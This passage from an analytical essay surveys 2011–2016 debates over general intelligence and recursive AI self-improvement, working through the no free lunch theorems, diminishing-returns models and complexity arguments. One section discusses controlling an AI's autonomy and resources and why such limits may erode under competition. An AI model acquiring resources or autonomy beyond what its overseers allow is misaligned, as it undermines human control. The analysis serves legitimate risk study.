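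Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google and Russell's co-author on the standard AI textbook, quoted Good in *Ask Not Can Machines Think* (2015) and objected that Good "fetishizes" intelligence as "a monolithic superpower". Norvig wrote that the smartest people are not always the most successful and that governments do not always adopt the wisest policies. He had recently spent an hour reading news about the Middle East and thinking, without finding a solution. He was pretty sure that a mind as good as a person's but a thousand times faster would not have found one either.

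Norvig was probably right, since a thousand hours is about half a year of full-time work and diplomats have spent far longer. Peace depends partly on what the parties will accept, and an outsider cannot change that by thinking harder. But a problem that nobody can solve is not a test of whether machines can outdo people.

The same goes for his example from computational complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems need. Suppose the only way to solve a puzzle is to try every setting of $n$ switches. There are $2^n$ settings, so a machine a million times as fast can handle only about 20 more switches in the same time. Limits like this rule out a machine that can solve every problem, but people face them too. Nobody can work out perfect play in chess, yet chess programs beat every human player.

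Tomaso Poggio, who directed a centre for the study of brains and machines at MIT, argued in *"Turing+" Questions* (2015) that intelligence is a set of solutions to "rather independent problems". Someone who looks at a photograph can say what is in it, who is in it, and what a girl in it is thinking about a boy. Recognising objects and recognising faces use rather distinct parts of the visual cortex, although the two tasks sound nearly the same. Poggio also compared the word "intelligence" to the word "life". Popular science journals once wrote about the problem of life as if a single discovery would solve it, but biologists now work on many different problems. He concluded that there is little reason to fear the sudden appearance of a superhuman thinking machine.

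This conclusion holds only if the separate problems also have separate solutions. Evolution may use different tissue for faces and for objects, but engineers train the same kind of network on both. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes how a few neural-network designs gradually replaced programs built for particular tasks. If many abilities rest on one method, improving that method can improve all of them at once. Despite this conclusion, Poggio thought that technologies of intelligence might be more dangerous in combination than separately, and that this risk probably needed constant monitoring.

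John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, went furthest in rejecting the idea that intelligence is one quantity. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, Tooby (2015) proposed that a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others, so he thought there was no master algorithm for general intelligence. He called it a delusion to see intelligence as a substance that one can have more or less of, and said this delusion had led researchers to keep adding neurons or transistors. Intelligence looks like such a substance because a parent seems to know everything a child knows and more.

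In Tooby's view, evolution built minds out of "idiot savants", programs that are brilliant in one field and useless elsewhere. One deals with facial expressions, another with contagion, another with the way objects move. A mind that bundles them together does more things well and fewer things badly, but some weaknesses always remain. The programs also have to share control. When Tooby was halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, his terror of falling got in the way of reaching safety.

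### Leading in everything

These essays conflate the claims that abilities are distinct, that they trade off against each other, and that no system can lead in all of them. Only the third claim would rule out a superintelligence, and the first two do not imply it.

Sprinting and shot put are distinct abilities, and they trade off, since muscle that helps with the shot may slow a runner down. But a professional decathlete still beats a typical office worker in all ten events.

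A trade-off limits what can be done with a fixed budget. Suppose skill depends only on practice, and Ann spreads 1,000 hours evenly over ten skills. Ben spends his 1,000 hours on one of them and beats her at it. Carol has 100,000 hours and puts 10,000 into each skill, so she beats both at all ten. She faces the same trade-off as Ann and Ben, but her budget is much larger. A computer could be in Carol's position if it has far more practice, memory or speed than a person.

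Tooby's own account allows for this. If adding programs keeps widening the range of things a mind does well, a large enough bundle could cover everything people do well. The things it still did badly might all be things people can't do well either. Tooby expected engineers to find a limitless supply of idiot savants that evolution had never tried.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, have since made a similar case with evidence from machine learning. Training one model on several tasks can hurt its performance, because the tasks compete for room in the network or push its settings in opposite directions. Researchers call this negative transfer. Goldfeder and colleagues point to AlphaFold, whose designers tailored both the model and its training to predicting the shapes of proteins. They argue that the same AI should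 not be used both for that task and for folding laundry.

They grant that learning one task can help with others that share its structure, and that a broad model can recover some of the specialist's advantage by sending each query to a specialised part of itself, which is close to Tooby's bundle. They may still be right that the best protein folder will be a specialist, but that compares one machine with another. Bostrom's superintelligence has to outperform people, and it can do that even if a different specialist machine beats it in every field.

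### The no free lunch theorem

Tooby offered no proof of the iron law, but the no free lunch theorems of the 1990s seem to provide one. They show that all learning methods do equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. According to *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), people often cite the theorems as proof that no general-purpose algorithm exists.

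A small case shows why the result holds. Suppose a program reads a string of 0s and 1s and guesses the next digit, and every continuation is equally likely. If it has read 0000, half of the possible strings continue with 0 and half with 1, so either guess is right half the time. The same is true after any other beginning, so every predictor scores 50% on average.

Now suppose each digit repeats the one before it 90% of the time. A predictor that always expects repetition scores 90%, and one that always expects a change scores 10%. In a world where digits change 90% of the time, the scores are reversed. So far this looks like Tooby's law, since the same habit makes a program smart in one world and stupid in the other.

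But a program can also learn which world it is in. Suppose it checks whether repetitions or changes were more common in the last three steps, and bets on the more common one. It picks the right habit about 97% of the time, so it scores about 88% in both worlds.

| Predictor | Digits repeat 90% of the time | Digits change 90% of the time | Every string equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always expects repetition | 90% | 10% | 50% |
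| Always expects a change | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Follows the majority of the last three steps | about 88% | about 88% | 50% |

In each world, the learner scores about two points below that world's specialist and 78 points above the specialist from the other world. The iron law amounts to only that small loss here. The theorem still holds because the learner does badly on strings that tend to break whatever pattern they have just shown. If all strings are equally likely, there are enough of these to cancel its successes.

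The theorem therefore limits generality across all possible worlds, but not in the same way across the structured world we live in. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption that random data are as likely as structured data absurd for any real situation. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint give the exact condition under which all search methods tie, and argue that the kinds of problem people face in practice are unlikely to meet it.

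Goldblum and colleagues measure the structure in data by how much the data can be compressed. A string has structure if a program shorter than the string can produce it. The chance that a random string can be shortened by 20 or more binary digits is less than one in 500,000, whereas real data usually compress well. To test whether different fields share this structure, they took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged them as images, and fed them to networks designed for photographs. The networks learned from the tables even though the tables had no spatial pattern. A bias toward simple patterns seems to be useful far beyond the field a network was designed for.

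Wolpert, the theorem's co-discoverer, agrees that it does not recommend treating all problems as equally likely. But in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he warns that knowing the world has structure does not tell you which algorithm suits it. Someone who knows only that a sequence of digits follows some pattern, for example, does not know whether to predict that the next digit will repeat or change. Finding out requires testing learners on actual problems, as Goldblum's group did.

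Every claim to general learning thus assumes some range of tasks, as *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who promises a machine that can learn anything. Bostrom can accept this argument, because his definition is already limited to the domains that people care about.

### People as specialists

Kevin Kelly, who had replied to Lanier a few weeks earlier, argued in *Call Them Artificial Aliens* (2015) that human thinking is "not general at all" and takes up a small corner of the space of possible minds. He thought Facebook could pick out a face from some 3 billion people online, which no human brain can do. In his view, the most valuable machines would think in ways that people cannot, and "AI" could just as well stand for "alien intelligence". He developed the idea in a longer essay in 2017.

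The same dispute resumed in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and one of Goldfeder's co-authors, said that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because human intelligence is highly specialised. People are terrible at chess, for example. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but held that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that nobody has unlimited time or memory, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

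LeCun's side is right about what people can do in practice, but that doesn't answer worries about superintelligence. If human abilities are only a small part of what is possible, a machine needs to cover only that part to surpass people at everything they do. Kelly's essay also contains a step from Good's argument. He wrote that people may first have to invent intermediate minds to help design some of the stranger ones.

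Someone can believe that machines have broad abilities without believing that intelligence is a superpower. In 2023 Norvig co-wrote an essay called "Artificial general intelligence is already here". Goldfeder and colleagues cite it as a product of confusion about the term, but it need not contradict Norvig's complaint about Good, because a machine can be competent at many things and still be unable to solve the problems of the Middle East.

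Steven Pinker accepted that a machine could in principle match and exceed the human mind, but in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (Pinker, 2015) he doubted that anyone would have a lasting economic reason to build one. He argued that the inventors of the car did not need to copy the horse, and that a device that drives a car or predicts an epidemic does not need to attract a mate or avoid rotting meat.

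Pinker was right that companies have little reason to copy a whole person, but they can have a good reason to build a machine with a wide range of abilities. A firm that sells one program for writing, translating and coding may not have to develop three. OpenAI's charter, which Goldfeder and colleagues quote, describes systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work", and The Decoder reports that the idea of general intelligence has attracted billions in investment. Companies now have the motivation that Pinker thought would probably never come, although nobody has tried to give machines human traits such as a dislike of carrion.

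### The general factor in human test scores

In *Mistaking Performance For Competence*, Rodney Brooks (2015) warned against judging machines as if they were people. He noted that dozens of chess programs had higher ratings than any human had ever reached, but they could not explain why a type of move was good and could teach people only by playing against them. Another program could label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy but could not locate the baby in it, and might also have labeled a collage of baby parts as a baby. A person who can write that label can also find the baby and would not mistake the collage for one.

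Newer systems can do some of what Brooks found missing, such as pointing to the baby, but his warning against inferring broader ability from success at one task is still sound. When a person does a task well, we usually assume they can do related things too, and we are often right.

Psychologists have studied one form of this pattern since 1904, when Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. John Carroll later reanalysed more than 400 studies and found positive correlations in all of them. Deary and colleagues explain that each study contained a general component, called the general factor or $g$, which accounted for around 40% of the differences in people's scores, and sometimes more. The rest comes from narrower abilities such as memory, from skills needed for a single test, and from luck.

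The general factor is useful for prediction, but people can still be much better at some tests than others. Suppose $g$ accounts for 40% of the variation in each of two tests, and the tests have nothing else in common. The correlation between them is 0.4. People who score 15 points above average on one test will, on average, score 6 points above average on the other. If scores follow a bell curve, about 63% of the people who are above average on one test are above average on the other, compared with 50% if the tests were unrelated.

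This counts against a simple reading of Tooby's law. If being good at one thing generally made people bad at others, many of the correlations would be negative. But the correlations don't rule out trade-offs within a single mind. Families that spend more on housing often spend more on cars too because they have more money, even though a dollar spent on one can't be spent on the other.

The general factor also does not prove that a single ability causes the scores. Spearman thought it reflected one, but in 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that overlapping processes could produce the same pattern. Suppose there are three unrelated mental processes, X, Y and Z, which vary equally between people. One test uses X and Y, another uses Y and Z, and the third uses X and Z. Any two tests share one process, so their scores have a correlation of 0.5. A statistician would find a general factor, even though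 no process is involved in all three tests.

In *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) defend a modern version of this idea. They argue that many tests draw on an overlapping set of attention processes, and that $g$ results from the correlations between abilities rather than causing them. Deary and colleagues accept the statistical finding but say that nobody knows what causes it.

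That makes it hard to apply $g$ to machines. $g$ describes how people differ, and people have similar brains and grow up in broadly similar ways. Tall people tend to have long arms and long legs, but a factory can build a robot with long arms and no legs. Similarly, chess programs beat everyone at chess but could do nothing else. Bensinger, too, saw no obvious reason to expect a number as informative as $g$ for AI, especially in its early stages.

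There is no good reason to rule it out either. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports signs of a general factor in a species whose brain is very different from ours, but cautions that the factor researchers find can depend on the tasks they choose and how varied their subjects are. To learn whether machines' abilities rise together, researchers have to give many AI systems many different tests. They have since begun to run factor analyses on the scores.

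## Why self-improvement might slow down: the arguments of 2011 to 2016

Even if the critics of general intelligence are wrong and a machine can become smarter across the board, it might find each improvement harder than the last. If so, Good's fourth premise fails and the gains dwindle. This objection is older than Bostrom's book. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman machine intelligence within thirty years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later expected the singularity around 2045, and the earliest critics in this section were responding to him.

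### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review*. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks their argument into steps. Human-level AI needs new software as well as faster computers. Researchers could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch, but Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045. *Existential risk from AI* quotes a passage in which they allow that a singularity "might one day occur", though after a very long time.

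Allen and Greaves's main reason was what they called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and have to keep extending their theories. A computer's memory consists of billions of identical transistors, but Allen and Greaves thought evolution had refined every circuit in the brain individually. So the brain gets harder to understand as people learn more about it. An economist quotes this passage in a blog post, *The Complexity Brake*, and sees the same pattern in cancer research and macroeconomics.

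They did not think scanning a brain would get around the problem. In a comparison reported in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they said a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because one also has to know how the parts work together.

Kurzweil replied within days in *Kurzweil responds* (Kurzweil, 2011). He complained that Allen seemed not to have read the book whose title the article played on, since the article cited only an essay from 2001. His more substantial answer was that the genome contains the brain's design and, by his estimate, compresses to about 50 million bytes, far too little to specify every circuit separately. This is a good reply to the claim about individually refined circuits. But it doesn't show that the brain is easy to understand, just as the rules of chess fit on a page and nobody has worked out perfect play.

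Others questioned whether engineers needed to understand the brain. Cannon (2011) argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand. In a LessWrong discussion, *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, a reader objected that Allen focused too much on copying human intelligence.

Later developments have supported these replies more than the article. Allen and Greaves wrote that without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, "we can't create the software that could spark the singularity". To show how brittle AI was, they noted that medical programs full of facts about the body could not deduce that a tightrope walker must have good balance. Language models now make deductions like this easily, though their developers still have no deep theory of cognition.

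The brake could still be real, because research can get harder even when nobody is trying to understand brains, but Allen and Greaves gave little evidence that it does. AI Impacts complained that judging the argument would take comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI, which the article did not supply. Science also does not always become more complicated. In the comments on the economist's post, one reader objected that Newton had simplified a hopelessly complex world, and another answered that Newton had revealed complexity nobody knew was there. Both have a point, because Newton's laws made it easier to predict a planet's position but also left mathematicians with the problem of three bodies that pull on one another.

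More importantly, the brake describes only how hard the research becomes. If each advance takes twice as much work as the last, but four times as much research effort is available, advances come twice as fast. The number of human scientists rarely grows that quickly. In recursive self-improvement, however, the results of the research add to the effort, so an argument against it has to compare how fast the difficulty grows with how fast the effort grows.

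### Chollet's simulation

In a 2012 blog post, *The Singularity is not coming*, the AI researcher François Chollet observed that scientific progress looked roughly linear even though the resources behind it had grown exponentially. The post came five years before a better-known essay on the same subject. The number of scientists had doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900, and had then grown tenfold in 50 years. Yet physics did not seem to have improved 50 times between 1940 and 1990. Computers had become a million times faster since 1960, but Chollet thought that knowledge of algorithms was only a few times broader.

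His proposed explanation was that early researchers take the best discoveries. To illustrate this, he simulated a new field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact between 0 and 100 and a random effort requirement between 0 and 100. Researchers entered the field one after another, and each chose the set of remaining discoveries that had the greatest total impact and required no more than 100 points of effort in total. Over 100 runs, the first researcher contributed an average of 801 impact points, the second 310 and the third 246.

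Chollet called this an exponential decrease, in which each contribution is a fixed fraction of the one before. The three numbers do not fit that description. The second researcher contributes 39% as much as the first, but the third contributes 79% as much as the second. If the first ratio had continued, the third researcher would have contributed 120 points.

A square root fits much better. Let impact and effort both run from 0 to 1, and spread $N$ discoveries evenly over all combinations. Researchers take the best bargains first, meaning the discoveries with the highest ratio of impact to effort. By the time they have taken everything with a ratio above some number $\lambda$, which is at least 1, the total effort $E$ and total impact $V$ are

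$$E = \frac{N}{6\lambda^2}, \qquad V = \frac{N}{3\lambda}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = \sqrt{\frac{2NE}{3}}.$$

With 100 discoveries, this formula predicts contributions of 816, 338 and 260 points. Chollet's figures are slightly lower because researchers cannot make part of a discovery, so they sometimes have a few points left over.

If total impact grows as the square root of effort, the $n$th researcher contributes roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. In a large field, the hundredth researcher still achieves about a twentieth as much as the first. If each contribution were 39% of the one before, the fifth researcher would achieve less than a twentieth as much as the first. The square-root pattern holds until the discoveries begin to run out, which happens after about 17 researchers if there are 100 discoveries and about 170,000 if there are a million.

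### A self-improving AI that stagnates

Chollet then imagined an AI that researches AI and builds each finding into itself. Its first discovery takes time $\Delta T$ and is worth $K$. Knowledge speeds up the search for more, by an amount that depends on a factor $f_t$, but the impact of each discovery is smaller than the last by a factor $f_i$, which is greater than 1. The total impact therefore approaches a ceiling, $C$. After $N$ discoveries, the rate of progress is about

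$$\frac{C\,K\,f_t}{\Delta T\,f_i^{\,N}},$$

which tends to zero as $N$ grows.

Suppose, for example, that each discovery adds half as much knowledge as the one before, and that the AI makes discoveries at a speed equal to its knowledge. The discoveries are worth 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, so knowledge never exceeds 2. Research speed therefore never exceeds 2 either, and every discovery takes at least half a unit of time. The eleventh takes about that long and adds less than a thousandth of a unit of knowledge. Making research speed depend more strongly on knowledge would not help for long, because the limit on knowledge would still limit the speed.

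So the stagnation comes from the assumption that impact shrinks geometrically, that is, by the same factor every time. With a gentler decline, the same machine behaves differently. Let the $n$th discovery be worth $n^{-a}$, where $a$ lies between 0 and 1. After many discoveries, knowledge $K$ is roughly $n^{1-a}/(1-a)$. If the AI makes discoveries at a rate proportional to its knowledge, then

$$\frac{dn}{dt} \propto n^{1-a}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \propto t^{1/a} \qquad \text{and} \qquad K \propto t^{(1-a)/a}.$$

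| Worth of the $n$th discovery | Total after 1,000 discoveries | How knowledge grows over time |
|---|---|---|
| Halves each time | just under 2 | levels off |
| $1/n$ | about 7.5 | roughly as the logarithm of time |
| $1/n^{1/2}$ | about 62 | in proportion to time |
| $1/n^{1/4}$ | about 236 | as the cube of time |
| Always 1 | 1,000 | exponentially |

Returns diminish in every row except the last. With $a = 1/2$, the shrinking value of discoveries and the growing speed of research cancel exactly, so the AI makes steady progress. With $a = 1/4$, knowledge grows a thousandfold whenever the elapsed time grows tenfold.

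Chollet's simulation belongs in the row with $a = 1/2$. Combined with his model of a self-improving AI, it yields linear progress without extra computing power, at least until discoveries run low. This matches his impression that progress is linear, but not his claim that the AI would soon stagnate.

The table also assumes that doubling knowledge doubles the speed of research. If it quadruples the speed instead, growth becomes exponential when $a = 1/2$ and reaches infinity in a finite time when $a = 1/4$. The outcome depends on how fast discoveries lose value and on how much each one helps with the next, and Chollet had measurements of neither.

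Chollet admitted that he had no data, so he chose random, evenly spread values and told readers to treat the model as something from "a random blog". He also allowed that progress might look exponential at first if there were enough big discoveries to make, and that an AI with exponentially growing computing power could make linear progress. New paradigms, such as the transistor, open up new discoveries, but he argued that paradigms, like discoveries, get harder to find. He later added a note citing a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen for supporting data.

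Any finite supply of discoveries eventually runs out but, as with Bostrom's curve, the AI's capability by that point is what matters.

### S-curves and chain reactions

In January 2015, two answers to Edge's annual question, both by people who knew the technology well, made further arguments about limits. In *Yes, But*, Neil Gershenfeld, a physicist at MIT, argued that new technologies grow exponentially at first (Gershenfeld 2015). The first doublings seem trivial, then a revolution appears to arrive, and at about that point growth limits usually set in. The curve becomes an S, and "the extreme hopes and fears disappear". Gershenfeld thought AI was going through this.

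An S-curve is a sensible expectation for almost anything that grows, but that does not establish how high the curve will rise. Suppose two quantities start at 1 and initially grow at the same rate, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 10,000. After 2 units of time they are at about 6.9 and 7.4, and an observer could hardly tell them apart. After 10 units they are at about 100 and 6,900. Gershenfeld offered no evidence that the ceiling for AI was low. Limits also do not always appear soon after people notice exponential growth. The computer scientist Toby Walsh observed a year later that Moore's law had been reasonably accurate since 1975. Doubling every two years for forty years is an increase of about a million times.

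Gershenfeld also proposed that intelligence might be "a collection of really good hacks". Programs had succeeded at chess by examining more moves, at the quiz show Jeopardy by storing more facts, and at translation by using more examples. If he was right, there may be no single missing insight that would suddenly lift a machine from below human level to far above it. Bostrom thought such an insight was one way a fast takeoff could start. But a machine could still speed up AI research if it were good at finding hacks.

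Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, did not think an explosion impossible, but he objected to the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction. It made AI sound like a dangerous material, which he called "Smartonium", that might go off if too much of it collected in one place. Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, argued that people would have to build a very particular kind of system, able to repeat four steps:

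1. It runs experiments on the world, since most science cannot advance by reasoning alone.
2. It discovers simplifying structures that make hard computing problems manageable.
3. It uses these to design and build new algorithms and computing devices.
4. It gives those new systems the autonomy and resources to repeat the process.

The second step is the one that could run out. Many problems, such as finding the best strategy in a game, take exponentially more computation as they get bigger, unless they have some structure to exploit. Looking up a name in a jumbled list of a million can take a million checks, but alphabetical order reduces this to about 20. An explosion would require the system to keep finding new structures of this kind. Dietterich thought few engineers would say that their field had run out of them, so his argument did not rely on this step failing.

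He knew of no system that had carried out the fourth step, and he thought people should concentrate on controlling that step. He expected rules on research into self-designing systems to be hard to enforce, but he thought limiting a new system's resources was easy, because engineers do so whenever they test one.

Dietterich was probably right that a chatbot will not turn into an intelligence explosion by accident, but the fourth step is less of a barrier than he made it sound. A company does not need an AI that hands out resources on its own authority if its managers are glad to approve them. They could run each new system because it is better at research than the old one, have it design the next, and get the same feedback with humans approving every round. Resource limits are easy to set in a test but harder to keep when the system is valuable and competitors are building their own.

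### Walsh on dogs, tipping points and learning to learn

In February 2016, Walsh, who worked at the University of New South Wales, made the most systematic case against an explosion. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) gave six arguments for doubting that a machine would redesign itself so successfully that its intelligence grew exponentially. Walsh still expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years. Markoff (2016) reported in the *New York Times* that year that most AI researchers, like Walsh, still discounted the idea of an explosion.

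Walsh defines a singularity so strictly that intelligence growing as the cube of time would not count as one, although people might have trouble telling the two apart.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, answered all six arguments in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). He had published much the same objections a year before Walsh, but he thought a singularity was more likely than not.

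Walsh first argued, adapting an example from Vinge, that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. In his view, intelligence takes more than speed, and in people it also takes years of experience. Yampolskiy replied that nobody had tried the experiment, and that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play decently. He added that an old Intel 286 processor is too slow for live speech recognition but could do it if it ran faster.

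The processor is a better example than the dog, because it already has a suitable program to run. Speed lets a system do more of what it can already do, so it would help a competent AI researcher do more AI research, but a faster dog could still do only what dogs do. Walsh also acknowledged that faster computers had helped AI to learn from larger data sets. In another of the Edge essays, which MIRI excerpted, the engineer Bart Kosko went further and credited AI's real advance to faster computers running old algorithms, which would mean that speed during training had made AI more capable.

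Walsh next challenged the idea that human intelligence is a tipping point. He argued that Copernicus and Darwin had taught people that they were less special than they thought, and that it was unclear whether a machine would have to pass the average person or the smartest one. He also thought the argument was circular, because it assumes that people are intelligent enough to build the machine that starts the explosion.

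Yampolskiy defended human intelligence as special by appealing to the Church–Turing thesis, which is roughly the claim that a person following rules can compute exactly what a general-purpose computer can. But this assumes that the person has unlimited time and paper, so it has little bearing on who can design a better AI by next year. A simpler reason the human level matters is that people currently do AI research, and a machine that could replace them would add greatly to the effort. The relevant standard is therefore the ability of AI researchers, whether or not that level is special in any other way. As for circularity, Walsh himself expected people to build superhuman AI, so the remaining question is whether that AI could improve itself quickly.

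His argument about "meta-intelligence" addresses this doubt. Walsh thought it one of the strongest of the six, and Yampolskiy agreed that it was probably the strongest. Walsh distinguished being good at a task from being good at getting better at it. Deep learning had greatly improved speech and image recognition, but recognising speech had done nothing to improve deep learning, which people had improved with their own intelligence. People also find it much easier to learn a particular skill than to become better learners in general, and average IQ scores have risen only slowly over the past century. The first version of the paper added that we use only a fraction of our brains' capabilities, but Walsh sensibly dropped this claim from a later version for *AI Magazine*.

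Yampolskiy answered that a superintelligence by definition surpasses people in every domain, including AI research. That follows, but it leaves open whether anyone can build one. A better answer is that people design algorithms by programming and running experiments, not by transcribing speech, so speech recognition was never going to improve deep learning. Walsh showed that most abilities do not feed back into AI research, but a few might. The Edge contributor Joscha Bach had already included AI programmers among the workers AI would replace.

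In October 2016 the programmer Maciej Ceglowski gave a funnier version of Walsh's objection in a talk, *The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He said he could not find the part of his brain that was good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and repeat the procedure until he was the greatest neurosurgeon who ever lived. He argued that an AI might be as interconnected as a brain. AI's successes, he said, came from training fairly simple networks on huge amounts of data, and a trained network had no part that someone could keep tweaking to make it better.

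His description of the networks was fair, but self-improvement does not require an AI to modify its own network while it runs. An AI could suggest a better training method, which its developers could use to train a new network from scratch. Ceglowski also doubted that every intelligent system would want to improve itself. He cited the smartest person he had ever met, a roommate who mostly lay around and played World of Warcraft. An AI like that roommate would not try to become smarter, but its developers would want to make it smarter and could assign it the work.

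### When shrinking gains add up

Walsh's argument about diminishing returns is closest to Chollet's. Many AI systems improve quickly at first and then hardly at all. Walsh noted that a system could keep improving itself forever and still not get very far. If it begins at 1 and the gains are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, it never gets past 2.

Yampolskiy answered with the harmonic series. If a system starts at 1 and its gains are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the gains also shrink towards zero, but the system passes 2 at the third gain and eventually passes every level. He was right that shrinking gains do not imply a limit.

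In practice, though, the harmonic series is nearly as discouraging as Walsh's. The system needs more than 12,000 improvements to reach 10 and about 272 million to reach 20. If the gains shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead, starting from the same level of 1, it reaches 10 after only 32 improvements. So improvement without a limit need not be an explosion, and predicting what will happen requires knowing how quickly the gains shrink. Yampolskiy thought it just as possible that returns would not diminish at all, but gave no evidence for treating the two possibilities as equal.

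The choice of scale is a problem here too, as it was for Bostrom's equation. Walsh raised the problem himself but assumed that some reasonable scale exists. His example depends on that assumption, because a limit of "twice as intelligent" is meaningless without a scale.

Such a limit could be misleading, because a machine that could never double its chess rating could still beat every living player. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the writer Gwern Branwen compares the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, with that of Komodo, a leading program in 2016. Komodo's rating of about 3358 is only 17% higher than Carlsen's 2882, but the rating formula predicts that Komodo would score about 94% against him and almost certainly win a five-game match.

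Walsh suggested that diminishing returns might also come from the subject matter, and he cited Allen and Greaves's complexity brake. Even if AI systems improve exponentially, the problems they must solve to get smarter may grow harder at a faster rate. This is the right comparison, but Walsh had no measurements for it either and mentioned only that some people think theoretical physics is running into such a brake.

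He also argued that intelligence itself may have limits. Some would be physical, like the speed of light. Others might emerge from complexity, like Dunbar's number, the limit of about 100 to 250 stable relationships that anthropologists have inferred from the relation between brain size and group size in primates. He saw no reason to think human intelligence was either close to such limits or far below them.

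Yampolskiy replied that the physical limits may be too distant to matter in practice. His speculation that the constants of physics might change was less convincing. A better example of a limit, from his earlier work, is that programmers have solved checkers, so more intelligence cannot improve on perfect play. Such limits apply to single tasks, and a player of a harder game has more room to improve. Dunbar's number is evidence against a fixed limit near the human level. It rests on a correlation in which species with larger brains live in larger groups, so one would expect a bigger brain to have a higher limit. Even Ceglowski allowed that the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as people or sixty thousand times as smart.

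### Computational complexity

Walsh's last argument came from complexity theory. Some problems become so much harder as they grow that even exponential improvements in computing cannot keep up. Others are undecidable, so no program can solve every case, however fast it runs. Walsh conceded that much of the theory concerns the worst case, and that AI often relies on rules of thumb that work well enough. But he thought these rules had limits too.

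Yampolskiy answered that a superintelligence doesn't have to solve undecidable problems, and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. Branwen set out the claims needed to conclude from complexity theory that AI will be weak, all of which are doubtful. Most important problems would have to be extremely hard. The best system could then solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, it would gain only a slight advantage from this, and that advantage would never amount to much.

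The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits each city on a list, is a textbook example of a problem that is extremely hard in the worst case. Yet computers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a tour of 1,904,711 places that was at most 0.0474% longer than the best one, a difference too small to matter to a delivery company. In other cases, a small advantage can matter a great deal. An investor who earns 1% a year more than everyone else will eventually be far richer.

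Branwen quotes the technologist Nathan Myhrvold, who found it comforting that some mathematical problems will always be hard for computers. Myhrvold also noted that programs already played chess and Go at superhuman levels. Those games are computationally hard too, so his own examples weaken his argument.

The writer Ramez Naam applied the objection more directly to self-improvement. In the posts that Branwen discusses, Naam pointed out that computational chemistry was still hard even though a dollar bought trillions of times more computing than in the 1950s. Designing minds might be hard in the same way. Naam calculated that if the difficulty rises with the square of the intelligence of the mind being designed, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

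This calculation cannot be right as it stands. Branwen observed that the AI could copy itself, and the copy would be 100% as intelligent. The calculation also overlooks what the team has already done. Suppose the team has intelligence 1 and builds an AI of intelligence 2 in a year, a task of difficulty 4. The AI works twice as fast, so in a year it can complete a task of difficulty 8 and build a successor of intelligence 2.83. The next two have intelligence 3.36 and 3.67, and the series approaches 4.

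That still supports Naam's broader claim that improvement would converge instead of running away. But the limit of 4 exists only because each designer gets one year. Given four years, a machine of intelligence 4 could build one of intelligence 8, which could build one of intelligence 16 in another eight years. More computers could shorten these times. So under these assumptions, squared difficulty rules out an explosion but not a machine far more intelligent than the team.

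Naam thought the difficulty might even be exponential, but the choice of scale matters again here. Suppose each doubling of research effort adds 100 points to a chess program's rating. Improvement measured in points is then exponentially difficult, yet after ten doublings the program is 1,000 points stronger and scores more than 99% against its former self. We cannot use complexity theory to determine whether AI research behaves like this, because its theorems concern precisely defined problems, and "build a better AI" is not one.

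### Feedback loops that fizzle

The economist Robin Hanson based his doubts on economics rather than on a theory of intelligence. According to notes published by Open Philanthropy (2016), he observed in an April 2016 conversation that economic models often contain quantities that could, in theory, drive each other into rapid growth, but that this rarely happens in practice. Changes that greatly increased the rate of innovation itself have also been extremely rare. He did not find a sudden jump in growth implausible in principle, but thought it very unlikely in the near future.

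This record is a good reason to distrust a feedback loop that has been proposed but not observed. It is less informative about machines that can do research, because few earlier technologies could do much of the work of inventing their successors. A better car, for example, did little to help engineers design the next one.

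## Kevin Kelly and François Chollet restate the case in 2017

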